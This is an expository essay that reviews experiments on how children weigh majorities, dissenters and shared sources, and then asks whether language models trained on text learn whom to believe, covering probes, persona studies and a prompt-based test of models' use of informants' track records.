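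Corriveau and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 33 children, because three pointing fingers may attract more attention than one. This time, a majority of two women pointed with one hand each, while the dissenter pointed with both. Three-year-olds still chose the majority's object 63% of the time, and four-year-olds 80%. The researchers leave open whether children thought the dissenter knew less or just found her less appealing. They suggest checking whether children also avoid dissenters when sharing and helping, where knowledge doesn't matter.

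Majorities are also unusually reliable about names. A word means what most speakers use it to mean, so three women who agree about "modi" are close to being right by definition, whereas three people who agree about how a machine works can easily all be wrong. Children seem to take this difference into account somewhat. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists an experiment by Pham and Buchsbaum (2020) in which 250 four- and five-year-olds preferred the majority more strongly in a language task than in a task about causes.

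### Majorities against better-informed dissenters

In the modi experiment, the children had no reason to think the dissenter knew more than anyone else. *Does the Majority Always Know Best?* (Einav, 2014) gave 103 children such a reason. Behind a screen, a puppet drew either a ball or an orange. The artist and three other puppets then each looked at the drawing and said what it was, out of earshot of one another. The artist said it was an orange, and the other three said it was a ball. For other children, an absent man had made the drawing, and the dissenting puppet had only taken it out of an envelope. The table shows how often, out of four drawings, children sided with the majority.

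| Age | The artist dissents | The puppet with the envelope dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 3.47 |

Children of every age followed the majority less when the dissenter was the artist. Five- and six-year-olds did so despite a clear preference for the majority, while four-year-olds had little preference to override, since their score of 2.31 is not reliably different from guessing. Einav suggests that younger children may need to see agreement all at once, as when three women point together, and may miss it when puppets speak one after another.

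The artist is an extreme case, though, because what he meant to draw determines what the drawing shows, however many onlookers disagree. A good track record is a much weaker reason to believe a dissenter, and young children do worse in such cases. *Can Children Balance Majority Size with Information Quality in Learning about Preferences?* (Buchsbaum, Gelpí and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Bernard and colleagues (2015) in which four-year-olds believed a previously unreliable majority over a previously reliable minority, while six-year-olds did the opposite.

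In experiments by Burdett and colleagues (2016) and others, four-year-olds also failed to favor an informant with past successes over a majority whose expertise they knew nothing about. This failure is less serious, because the evidence on the two sides can be nearly equal in strength. Three independent strangers who are each right 60% of the time multiply the odds of their shared answer by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, while a single informant who is right 80% of the time multiplies them by 4 in the other direction.

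To separate reasonable deference from a bias towards majorities, an experiment needs a larger group that clearly has less information. Buchsbaum and colleagues set this up with paper dolls and two closed boxes, each holding a toy or a snack. In one group, every doll looked into both boxes, then stood beside one box and said its contents were better. In the other group, only the first doll looked. It whispered to the second, which repeated the recommendation and whispered to the third, and so on. The child then chose a box.

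Because the dolls were reporting preferences, the researchers assumed that some fraction of people like the same item best, and estimated it at three-quarters from the children's choices when the groups were equal in size. Each doll that has looked therefore multiplies the odds that its preferred box holds the more popular item by 3. With three lookers on one side and a hearsay group of five on the other, a listener who tracks sources counts three observations against one, which gives odds of 9 to 1. This listener would choose the lookers' box 70% of the time rather than 90%, because a quarter of listeners would prefer the less popular item. A listener who counts heads would choose it 30% of the time. The table compares these two predictions, calculated from the researchers' formula, with what people did in each experiment.

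| Lookers against hearsay group | Tracks sources | Counts heads | Children aged about 4 to 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 73% | 50% | Preferred lookers | Preferred lookers |
| 4 against 6 | 73% | 30% | No clear preference | Preferred lookers |
| 3 against 5 | 70% | 30% | No clear preference | Preferred lookers |
| 1 against 7 | 50% | 25% | Preferred hearsay group | No clear preference |

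The 241 adults behaved like the listener who tracks sources. The children did so only when the groups were the same size. When the sizes differed, an equal mixture of the two strategies fitted their choices better than either strategy alone. Confusion could also produce the "no clear preference" results, but not the children's preference for the group of seven. In a repeat of the 4-against-6 experiment, most children also understood which group was larger and who had whispered to whom. Since each child made only two choices, we can't tell whether individual children were drawn to both strategies or whether some tracked sources while others went by group size.

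### How large the majority is

In *The Development of Adaptive Conformity in Young Children*, Morgan, Laland and Harris (2015) varied the size of the majority much more finely. They tested 122 children, mostly between three and eight years old, at a science museum in Boston. Each child saw two arrays of dots for three and a half seconds, one belonging to Big Bird and one to Grover, and said who had more. The child then watched a film of ten women raising their hands for one character or the other. A computer picked the film at random, so the vote could be anything from unanimous to evenly split. The child could then change their answer.

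Morgan and colleagues wanted to know whether children respond to a majority in proportion to its size. A child who does so will follow a seven-to-three majority 70% of the time. Researchers who study cultural evolution use the word *conformist* only for someone who follows it more often than that. After adjusting for each child's own first impression, Morgan and colleagues estimated that children of any age would follow a unanimous group about 90% of the time. Three- and four-year-olds treated all split votes alike, even nine to one. Six-year-olds responded roughly in proportion. Seven-year-olds were conformists and gave a seven-to-three majority almost as much weight as a nine-to-one majority.

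The odds calculation supports the seven-year-olds' conformist response. If each woman is right only 60% of the time and judges independently, a vote of seven to three gives odds of 1.5 to the fourth power, about 5 to 1, that the majority is right, which is a probability of 84%. A child who gives the majority only 70% is giving it too little weight. The calculation would be quite different if the seven had all followed one neighbour.

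The three-year-olds' indifference to a nine-to-one vote is hard to reconcile with the modi experiment, where children of the same age followed three women against one. Morgan and colleagues doubt that the children failed to see that nine is more than one. They think children this age notice that informants disagree but don't know what to do about it. The way the votes were shown may also matter, because children in the modi experiment could see three women pointing at one object at once, while the women in the dots film voted for each character in turn.

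Another study also found that a single dissenter weakens a majority's influence. In *What Makes Children Defy Majorities?*, Enesco, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2016) asked Chinese and Spanish preschoolers to name objects, interpret social situations and make moral judgments. Their test statistics imply that children sided with the majority in 83% of choices when it was unanimous and in 70% when there was one dissenter.

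The children in the dots experiment deferred to others only slightly more when the two arrays were hard to tell apart, even though others' answers are most useful when one's own evidence is poor. From about four years old, they tended to stick with their first answer regardless of how good it was, and this tendency grew with age.

### Many speakers, one source

A claim can become common because many people found it out, because many people repeated it, or because one person kept saying it. *Repetition bias* means favouring a claim because it appears more often, even when no new source supports it. Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, tested four-year-olds for this bias, using cartoon circles with faces and a box that held either a brush or a key. Two characters looked inside. One had no friends, and the other whispered to two friends who had not looked. When the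 second character and her two friends each said "key" and the friendless character said "brush", children tended to believe the group of three. When the second character said "key" three times herself and her friends stayed silent, another group of children showed no preference, even though they had heard "key" more often.

In the first case only one of the three friends had looked, so the children were choosing one observation over another. Kim and Spelke suggest that the children favored hers because the other two friends' agreement implied that they considered her accurate and honest. This is an exception to the rule that copied testimony adds no evidence. If people wouldn't repeat what an unreliable witness told them, their repeating a claim is evidence that the witness is reliable.

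In Kim and Spelke's next version, the sociable character announced that she would pretend to know what was in the box, then told her friends what she had made up. The 16 new children mostly believed the loner, who had looked inside. Four-year-olds can therefore reject a consensus if they watch somebody make it up. With only 16 children in each version, the size of these preferences is uncertain.

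A consensus with a good but shared source is a subtler problem. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, gave it to four- and five-year-olds in two experiments, with 108 and 192 children. An experimenter had one jar of mostly red balls and one of mostly yellow, each with a ratio of five to one, and secretly drew from one of them. Informants looked at a ball that the child could not see and said which jar they thought it came from. Sometimes each member of the majority had a separate ball, and sometimes they passed round a single ball in a cup. The evidence on the other side was either one more informant with a different ball or a ball that the child received. (The second experiment used toy fish and frogs, always with a majority of three.)

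If informants always name the jar that best fits their ball, three separate red balls multiply the odds on the red jar by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. One yellow ball divides them by 5, which leaves odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% probability that the jar is red. If the three informants shared one red ball, their testimony multiplies the odds by only 5. The yellow ball cancels that, so the listener should be undecided.

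Children's choices did not differ reliably between separate and shared evidence in either experiment. But the source of the opposing evidence made a large difference, as these approximate figures show.

| Children who chose the majority's jar | Another informant disagreed | The child's own ball or toy disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 60% | 25% |
| Second experiment | 72% | 45% |

Children could do the arithmetic involved. In a third experiment, Gelpí and colleagues removed the informants and showed 192 children the toys in clear cups. With three toys of one kind and one of the other, about 81% chose the jar that fitted the three. With one of each, 53% chose the jar that fitted the first toy, close to an even split. Children also no longer gave extra weight to their own toy. The researchers conclude that four- and five-year-olds can reason from evidence they see, but have trouble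 working out what evidence somebody else's statement is based on. They rely instead on what they are sure of, such as the number of speakers or the ball in front of them.

One of the experiments with paper dolls gave a more favorable result. Two groups of three repeated hearsay, one group from three different dolls and the other from a single doll, and 24 preschoolers leaned towards the group with separate sources. The children could see and count the source dolls, whereas the balls were hidden. Because the groups were the same size, a child who tracked the sources also did not have to go against a majority. Together, the two results suggest that preschoolers can notice a shared source when it is visible and nothing competes with it.

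From about age six, children become more dependable at judging whether a group's members reached their answers independently. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment from *Says Who?* (Aboody, Yousif and colleagues, 2022) about which way a hamster had run. Six-year-olds thought a group more likely to be right if its members had drawn on three original informants instead of one, but five-year-olds did not. Gelpí and colleagues also describe an experiment by Einav (2018) in which children aged eight and nine preferred a group whose members had answered separately over one whose members had looked at each other's answers. Five-year-olds preferred the group that had looked, perhaps because they took copying as a sign that the first person was worth copying.

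Adults make a similar mistake. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found that adults believed a consensus based on a single source as much as one based on several independent sources, a result psychologists call the *illusion of consensus*. However, Gelpí and colleagues report that adults who did the jar task distinguished shared from separate evidence much as the calculation requires, and that other adults gave a false consensus less weight when experimenters drew attention to the common source. Adults evidently can discount copies but often don't think to, perhaps because the source of a claim is usually harder to see than it was in the jar task.

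A large majority can rest on little evidence even when everyone in it reasons well. Suppose people take turns drawing a ball from the hidden jar, looking at it privately, and announcing which jar they think it is. The first two see red and say "red". The third sees yellow, but two red balls against one yellow still favor the red jar by 5 to 1, so she also says "red". She would have said "red" whatever she saw, and so will everyone after her. A tenth person would hear nine people agree, but their guesses would reflect the evidence of only two balls. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

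### Believing or going along

A child who gives the majority's answer may believe it, or may only be avoiding a disagreement. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes two experiments that tried to distinguish these possibilities. Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds conformed more when they answered aloud in front of others than when they pointed in private. Corriveau and Harris had adults name the same wrong line as the longest of several, and some children repeated their answer. But when the children had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on their own perception.

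Those children could see the right answer, so they had a private opinion to hold back. A child asked about a modi or a hidden drawing has no such opinion, and choosing the majority's answer reveals little about how firmly she believes it. Films, puppets and cartoon circles probably exert less social pressure than classmates in the room, but the experimenter asking the question is still there. *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine agreeing opinions, reports that larger groups sway adults even in their private answers, so adults do not defer only to be seen agreeing.

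If children used a claim to work out something else, that would be better evidence that they believed it. Corriveau and Harris (2010) describe experiments of this kind in which a single adult gave something a name that did not match its appearance. When the adult signalled that the name was deliberate ("You're not going to believe this, but this is actually a bird"), four-year-olds generally accepted it, and preschoolers who accept such a name often draw conclusions from it.

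## Why predicting text might, or might not, teach a model whom to believe

A child who repeats the majority's answer may or may not believe it. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, regardless of whether the model believes what the text says. On a page from a flat-Earth website, a model that predicts the page will say the Earth is flat scores better than one that predicts it will say the Earth is round. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning which sources tend to make which claims, but it is less clear whether it rewards favouring true claims over false ones.

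### What the training score rewards

Suppose half of all documents come from source A, whose statements are true 95% of the time, and half from source B, whose statements are true 60% of the time. Nothing in a document shows which source wrote it. Before reading any of it, a good predictor should expect a true statement with probability

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

If the first statement is true, the probability that A is the author rises from 0.5 to 0.475/0.775, or about 0.61. The probability that the next statement will be true is then 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.60, or about 0.81. A false first statement has a larger effect, because A rarely makes false statements.

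| What the document has said so far | Probability that A wrote it | Probability that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.775 |
| One true statement | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Five true statements | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| One false statement | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Two false statements | 0.02 | 0.61 |

A rational listener would judge the source's reliability by the same rule as a predictor, but would use the result differently. A child who hears a woman call a brush a plate trusts the woman less and still calls it a brush. A predictor also lowers its estimate of the woman's reliability, but then assigns a higher probability to further wrong names from her, so it should produce some if asked to continue her speech. It must distinguish the statements A would make from those only B would make, but it need not represent either kind as correct.

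Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes language models as probability models trained to reproduce the distribution of text in their data. Training uses a logarithmic score, in which the penalty for each statement is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Over many statements, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

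In the example, a model that always gives the true statement a probability of 0.775 incurs an average penalty of 0.77 bits. A model that always gives it 0.99 incurs 1.51 bits, because the penalty for each false statement is so large. A model that uses the right probability for each source incurs only 0.63 bits. Training therefore pushes a model to learn about sources and away from treating every statement as almost certainly true. When the source is anonymous, the benefit of inferring it is small at first, since a single earlier statement lowers the average penalty only from 0.77 to 0.75 bits.

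All this concerns what a model predicts a source will say. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a separate question, how much a model's weights absorb from each source, using tags that marked text as reliable or unreliable.

### Grouping sources into personas

Real training data has millions of sources, and most of them have said nothing about most subjects, so a model would rarely find a track record for a given source on a given subject. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way round this. Sources that are usually right, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, resemble one another in style and agree on many facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona", infer from a prompt whether that persona is likely to be writing, and continue accordingly. It could then predict that a source will be right about medicine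 because that source was right about history.

They looked for such a persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Using the question alone, the best probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The probe beat guessing in all but one of the six largest subject categories, so it was not just detecting subjects that Alpaca was good at. It may have been detecting the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

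Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of its answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. If the model had only been learning facts, training on true answers about blood types should not have improved its answers about the climate.

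But the result may be partly due to the test. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by learning to say no. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a general habit carries over to new questions is therefore better for being wrong than for being right.

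Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic to see what in the training data could produce a persona. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so 3 and 2 could give either 5 or 1. They chose one meaning at random for each operator and called it true. Every equation began with a label for the "agent" that wrote it. In some training sets, two agents mostly used the true meaning of every operator and two mostly used the false one. In others, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

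Probes for truthfulness generalized better to new operators when the truthful agents formed a group. In another test, the model had to predict how new agents would use a fourth operator, based on how they had used three others. When the training data contained a truthful group, the model predicted that an agent who had been right about the first three would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data had been wrong about that operator.

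Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing. The model seems to have computed both answers and then produced the one that agent would give.

But the researchers had picked the "true" meanings at random, so swapping the labels would not have changed the structure of the training data. The model learned that there were two camps, but nothing in the data marked either as right. Outside the experiment, conspiracy theorists also share a style and a set of beliefs. A model can use a persona to extend trust from one subject to another, but something else has to make the truthful persona its default.

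### Do true answers have an advantage?

One reason predicting text might lead a model to the truth is that true statements agree with each other, while errors vary. A sum, for example, has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. Suppose 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer then appears in 6% of documents, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies will be right if it gives its most probable answer.

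A model can match how often answers appear in its training text without preferring true ones. A stronger version of the argument is that training should favour correct answers beyond their frequency. Correct sums should be easier to learn because one rule generates them all, while a model has to memorize each random error separately.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. He calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to that solution and to every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

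When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights. It was below 50% in three smaller models, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong solutions that had never appeared in training. When the errors all followed the same false rule, no model favoured the correct solution.

A more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have made the result look much better. The same model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one 87% of the time. But when errors are random, the model spreads probability across many wrong solutions, so the correct one can easily be more probable than any single wrong one. Krestnikov relied on this measure in an earlier version of the paper and has withdrawn three of that version's claims, including that models filter out false rules more strongly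 when the rules are more complicated.

Further experiments used models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights, and tested them on problems they had not seen.

| Errors in the training text | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| Random | 55–57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49–51% |
| One of ten wrong offsets, chosen by a digit in the problem | 43–45% |

In the bottom row, the errors varied from problem to problem, but a model could learn to predict them, and that was enough to remove the correct solution's advantage. It is unclear whether these models favoured the false solutions or just gave the correct one less probability. They still gave it more than the particular error that the rule would have chosen. One consistent rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception to the pattern. It left the correct solution with 56% at 86 million weights,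 and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

The advantage of truth, then, is modest and depends on errors being unpredictable. But many real errors are predictable. People who believe that blood type affects personality all make the same mistake, and so do people who copy a wrong date from the same encyclopedia. When Krestnikov made a consistent false rule more common than the truth by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at four to one, in 90%. In another test, he took a set of Wikipedia paragraphs and, in half of them, replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models did not prefer the genuine paragraphs.

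A large model trained on real text might do better, because a false claim about the real world has more facts to be consistent with. Someone who claims that Paris is in Japan must also relocate the Seine, the Channel Tunnel and the French Revolution, or the rest of the corpus will contradict them. Krestnikov's false rules had no such related facts. But this helps only with claims that are connected to many others, and a wrong birth date or a wrong budget for an obscure agency contradicts almost nothing.

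### How a model comes to represent truth

Researchers have often found that a weighted sum of a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and that the same sum works across unrelated subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how predicting text could produce such a sum. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements, a model that detects a false statement can better predict what comes next.

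To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were labeled false, but two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the text. An accurate article reporting that several things did not happen would look like a cluster of falsehoods.

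Their main experiment used a very small model and sequences of four tokens, a subject and an attribute and then another of each, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Within 1,000 batches of training, the model had memorized the correct attributes and predicted them everywhere, even after a wrong one. Its activations began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

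In a simplified version of the model, the researchers could follow the mechanism. When the model reads a subject and its attribute, it retrieves the attribute it has memorized and subtracts the one in the text. The two largely cancel out if they match, and leave a larger remainder if they don't. A later step rescales the activations to a fixed size, so a larger remainder shrinks the signal for the next prediction and makes that prediction less confident. The mechanism doesn't need style or any other outward sign of reliability.

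Ravfogel and colleagues make clear that "true" here means "usual in the training data". If most of the sequences had given Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would have marked Paris as the error. The mechanism checks new testimony against most of the earlier testimony, so it inherits any error that most sources share.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on simple facts about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable when two false sentences preceded the question than when two true ones did. We would expect this result from the example with sources A and B, and it is nearly the opposite of selective trust. A child who hears a speaker make two mistakes has reason to rely more on her own knowledge, whereas the model relied less on its own and answered more as the unreliable speaker would.

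### Why finding a signal is not enough

A probe can show that researchers can work out a fact from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover whether a passage mentions the weather, even if that has no effect on how the model answers a question about the passage's author. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

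Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the difference between Llama's average activations for true and for false sentences, and added a multiple of that difference while the model was processing text. Correct answers tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The model evidently still had the information it needed to answer correctly, and its representation of truth affected whether it did.

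Evidence about trustworthiness is less complete. Yeo and Churina studied three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion weights, using 1,400 people's accounts of things they had bought. Readers had rated the accounts for trustworthiness. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe in each model distinguished high-rated from low-rated accounts with 62% to 67% accuracy.

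Picking the best head inflates the result. Llama has about a thousand heads, and the test set had about 280 accounts. If the two groups were equal in size and no head carried any useful information, the best probe could still reach nearly 60% by chance. Probes on whole layers, of which there are far fewer, did at least as well, so the signal is probably real, though weak.

It is unclear what the signal means. The prompt told each model to judge whether the review seemed trustworthy and to answer "high" or "low", and the probes used activations from the last token before that answer. They may therefore have picked up a judgment that the model formed only because the prompt asked for it. The ratings also measured how sincere a customer sounded to readers, and a sincere customer can be wrong. Most importantly, Yeo and Churina did not alter the signal to see what would happen. A model might represent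 a text as untrustworthy and still repeat its claims, just as a child might remember which woman made the mistakes and still prefer the name she used.

### Learners or libraries?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) would say that comparing models with children is a mistake. Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist who has spent decades studying how children learn. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, she and her colleagues compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Humans perceive a changing world, act on it, and revise their ideas when those ideas turn out to be wrong. Models, they write, have "no conception of truth and falsity" and generate text from the patterns in their data.

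On this view, it makes little sense to ask whom a model trusts. The model is like a library, which holds books by astronomers and astrologers but has no beliefs about what they say. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this position *bibliotechnism* and examines it in detail. When a printer copies a sentence, the copy gets its meaning from the author's original, not from anything the printer believes or intends. A bibliotechnist thinks everything a model writes gets its meaning in the same way, including sentences nobody has written before.

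Gopnik's objection is mainly about feedback. As Farrell explains it in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, people's writing preserves the results of their experiments with the world, but a model trained on that writing does no experiments and cannot use them to correct itself. A child told something surprising about an object can pick it up and check, and many do. According to the John Templeton Foundation, when asked what would change her view, Gopnik named a system that could explore the outside world by itself and revise its beliefs as a result.

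The contrast is less sharp in the experiments on selective trust. A four-year-old knows that the woman who called a brush a plate was wrong because other people taught the child the word "brush". The child is checking one person's testimony against testimony she accepted earlier, and never has to do anything to the brush. A model can in principle do the same, and the subtraction in Ravfogel's small model is a simple example. Gopnik's point is stronger when a child can check a claim by looking inside the box.

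Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, takes a position between the two. Text carries the effects of past correction. For example, doctors revised what counts as a fever as thermometers improved, and a model trained on medical writing learns the revised figure without measuring anything itself. But the model has no way to notice a new error. If the facts change after training, nothing connects the change to what the model says. Reynolds would therefore judge a model together with the tools, records and reviewers it has for a given task. A model that can write a program, run it, see a test fail and fix the mistake has a live connection to the facts about that program, but the same model has no such connection when it answers a question about lead in a water sample without a measurement to consult.

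This makes the comparison with children a matter of degree. It also predicts that access to documents should help most where the model lacks a record, and that running code should help most with code. Training on people's ratings should make a model more pleasant to talk to before it makes it more accurate. If any one kind of improvement helped equally with everything, Reynolds's scheme would be wrong.

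The other reply is that developers no longer train models only to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A computer can check the result if the task is to solve a mathematical problem or write software. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argues that this kind of training is refuting the critics who call language models glorified autocomplete. Shalizi, one of Gopnik's co-authors, acknowledges in a footnote that training can deliberately aim at something other than matching the distribution of the original text, and that training on human feedback already does so to some extent.

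A checkable outcome changes the incentive in the example of sources A and B, because a model that gets credit only for correct answers gains nothing by imitating B's errors. Whether it also learns whom to believe depends on the tasks. A math problem with no documents attached involves no sources, so solving it may teach a model to reason well but not whom to believe. But suppose the prompt for a programming task contains both an official manual and an out-of-date forum post. If the model follows the post, its program fails, and over thousands of such tasks it could learn to prefer manuals.

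Nobody can run a test of that sort on most of what people tell each other, because no program can check in a few seconds when a king was born or whether a witness is honest. A model would have to apply what it learned about manuals and forum posts to historians and witnesses. The fine-tuning experiments on Alpaca suggest that such transfer can be much weaker on a new set of questions than on the original one.

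## Models shown an informant's track record, expertise or motives

The experiments on children are easy to turn into prompts. An experimenter can write out what two informants claimed in the past and what turned out to be true, then ask a model about a new claim. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) did this with six instruction-tuned models from five developers.

The prompt describes Harrow, an invented village on a river. Each week for 20 weeks, two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast something about the river, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross. A log lists each forecast beside the outcome. One man was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than chance.

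Guan then had one of the men endorse a new claim and asked the model how likely the claim was to be true, from 0 to 100. The *source contrast* is the rating when the better forecaster endorses a claim minus the rating when the worse one does. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others were matched pairs of explanations for something that had happened in Harrow. For example, one pair was that a summer fever started in the goat pens and that the spirits of the burial ground sent it.

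| Model | Contrast: new forecasts | Contrast: natural causes | Contrast: spiritual causes | Rating of spiritual causes nobody endorsed | Spiritual contrast if the record counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 25 |
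| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. If we estimate reliability as in the naming experiments, the better forecaster's is 19/22, or 0.86, and the worse one's is 0.5. Under the formula for updating on testimony, the contrast between them should then be 36 points for a forecast that starts at 50. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record about half as much weight as they should have.

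This is the closest copy of the standard experiment on children, but it is easier because the log stays in the prompt for every question. A model only has to read the log and apply it, without remembering who said what or learning anything about either man. GPT-5 still did not read the log perfectly. When Guan asked how often the better forecaster had been right, its answers averaged 14.25 weeks instead of 18.

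### How far a record should reach

Five models gave the better forecaster more credit on the hidden natural causes of fevers and blights, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave him as much credit there as on the river. That seems generous, since someone can forecast a river well and know nothing about fevers or blights. Preschoolers who saw an informant name dogs badly distrusted that informant on other subjects too, but they didn't extend their trust in a dog expert beyond dogs. The models may also have extended only their distrust, because a difference in credit between the two forecasters can come from trusting the better one more or the worse one less.

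Llama favored the forecaster with the better record on further forecasts but on almost nothing else, not even other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper.

The record had almost no effect on spiritual causes in any model. This could be good judgment, because skill at forecasting water levels is little evidence of knowledge about ghosts. Or the models might have found the spiritual claims so unlikely that no endorsement could change their ratings. The last column of the table helps separate these explanations by showing the contrast expected if each model had counted the record in full. It applies the updating formula to the model's rating of the spiritual claims when nobody had endorsed them. (The figures would be somewhat lower if some of the eight claims started with much higher ratings than others.) Low prior belief could fully explain the results for Qwen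 and Llama. It doesn't explain Sonnet's contrast of zero, because counting the record in full would have produced a contrast of about 20 points.

Guan tested the question more directly by telling the models to answer as lifelong residents of Harrow, where everyone knows that the river, the mill and the burial ground have spirits. With this instruction, spiritual claims started much higher.

| As a village resident | Spiritual causes, no endorsement | Contrast: natural | Contrast: spiritual | Spiritual contrast if he credits a measuring post | Spiritual contrast if he credits a river spirit |
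|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Sonnet | 45.8 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 | −2.2 | −4.7 |
| Qwen | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 | −15.6 | 3.8 |

Qwen now applied the informant's track record as much to spiritual causes as to natural ones, so low prior belief had probably been the obstacle. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still applied it far less to spiritual causes, although their ratings had plenty of room to rise. DeepSeek also applied it less to spiritual causes, but the gap was smaller.

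A model that ignores a record because the record is irrelevant should start to use it once it becomes relevant. The last two columns test this. In some prompts, the better forecaster said he read a marked post in the water. In others, he said a river spirit showed him what would happen. In a village where spirits exist, someone who credits a spirit and is right 18 times in 20 has given some evidence that he hears from spirits. Sonnet responded as if it had weighed this evidence, and its contrast on spiritual causes rose to about 21 points.

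Haiku, GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not respond that way. They seem to have applied a fixed rule about spiritual claims rather than judged what the record shows, unless they treated a river spirit as knowing nothing about the burial ground. These conclusions are tentative because Guan collected only one response to each prompt and used only eight pairs of claims. Asking a model to answer as a believer also changes more than its prior belief.

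When the models answered as themselves, crediting the spirit instead of the post lowered the better forecaster's contrast on natural causes in every model, by about 5 to 18 points, even though his forecasts were equally accurate in both cases. GPT-5's contrast fell from 11.5 to −4.7, so it trusted him slightly less about goat pens than the man whose forecasts were no better than chance.

Children similarly prefer an informant who answered unaided to one who was right only with help. Those children saw the informant get help, whereas the models had only the forecaster's own account of his method. Haiku and Qwen discounted his views on natural causes at least as heavily when he credited an intuitive sense of the river as when he credited the spirit, so the spirit itself may not have been the problem for them. Perhaps they discounted his views because nobody could check either method.

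### Scientists, gurus and mysteries

Guan's other two studies repeat experiments first run on adults. In one of those experiments, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of grand but meaningless statements ("It is in refining that we are guided") on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.34 when the speaker was a scientist and 3.69 when the speaker was a spiritual leader.

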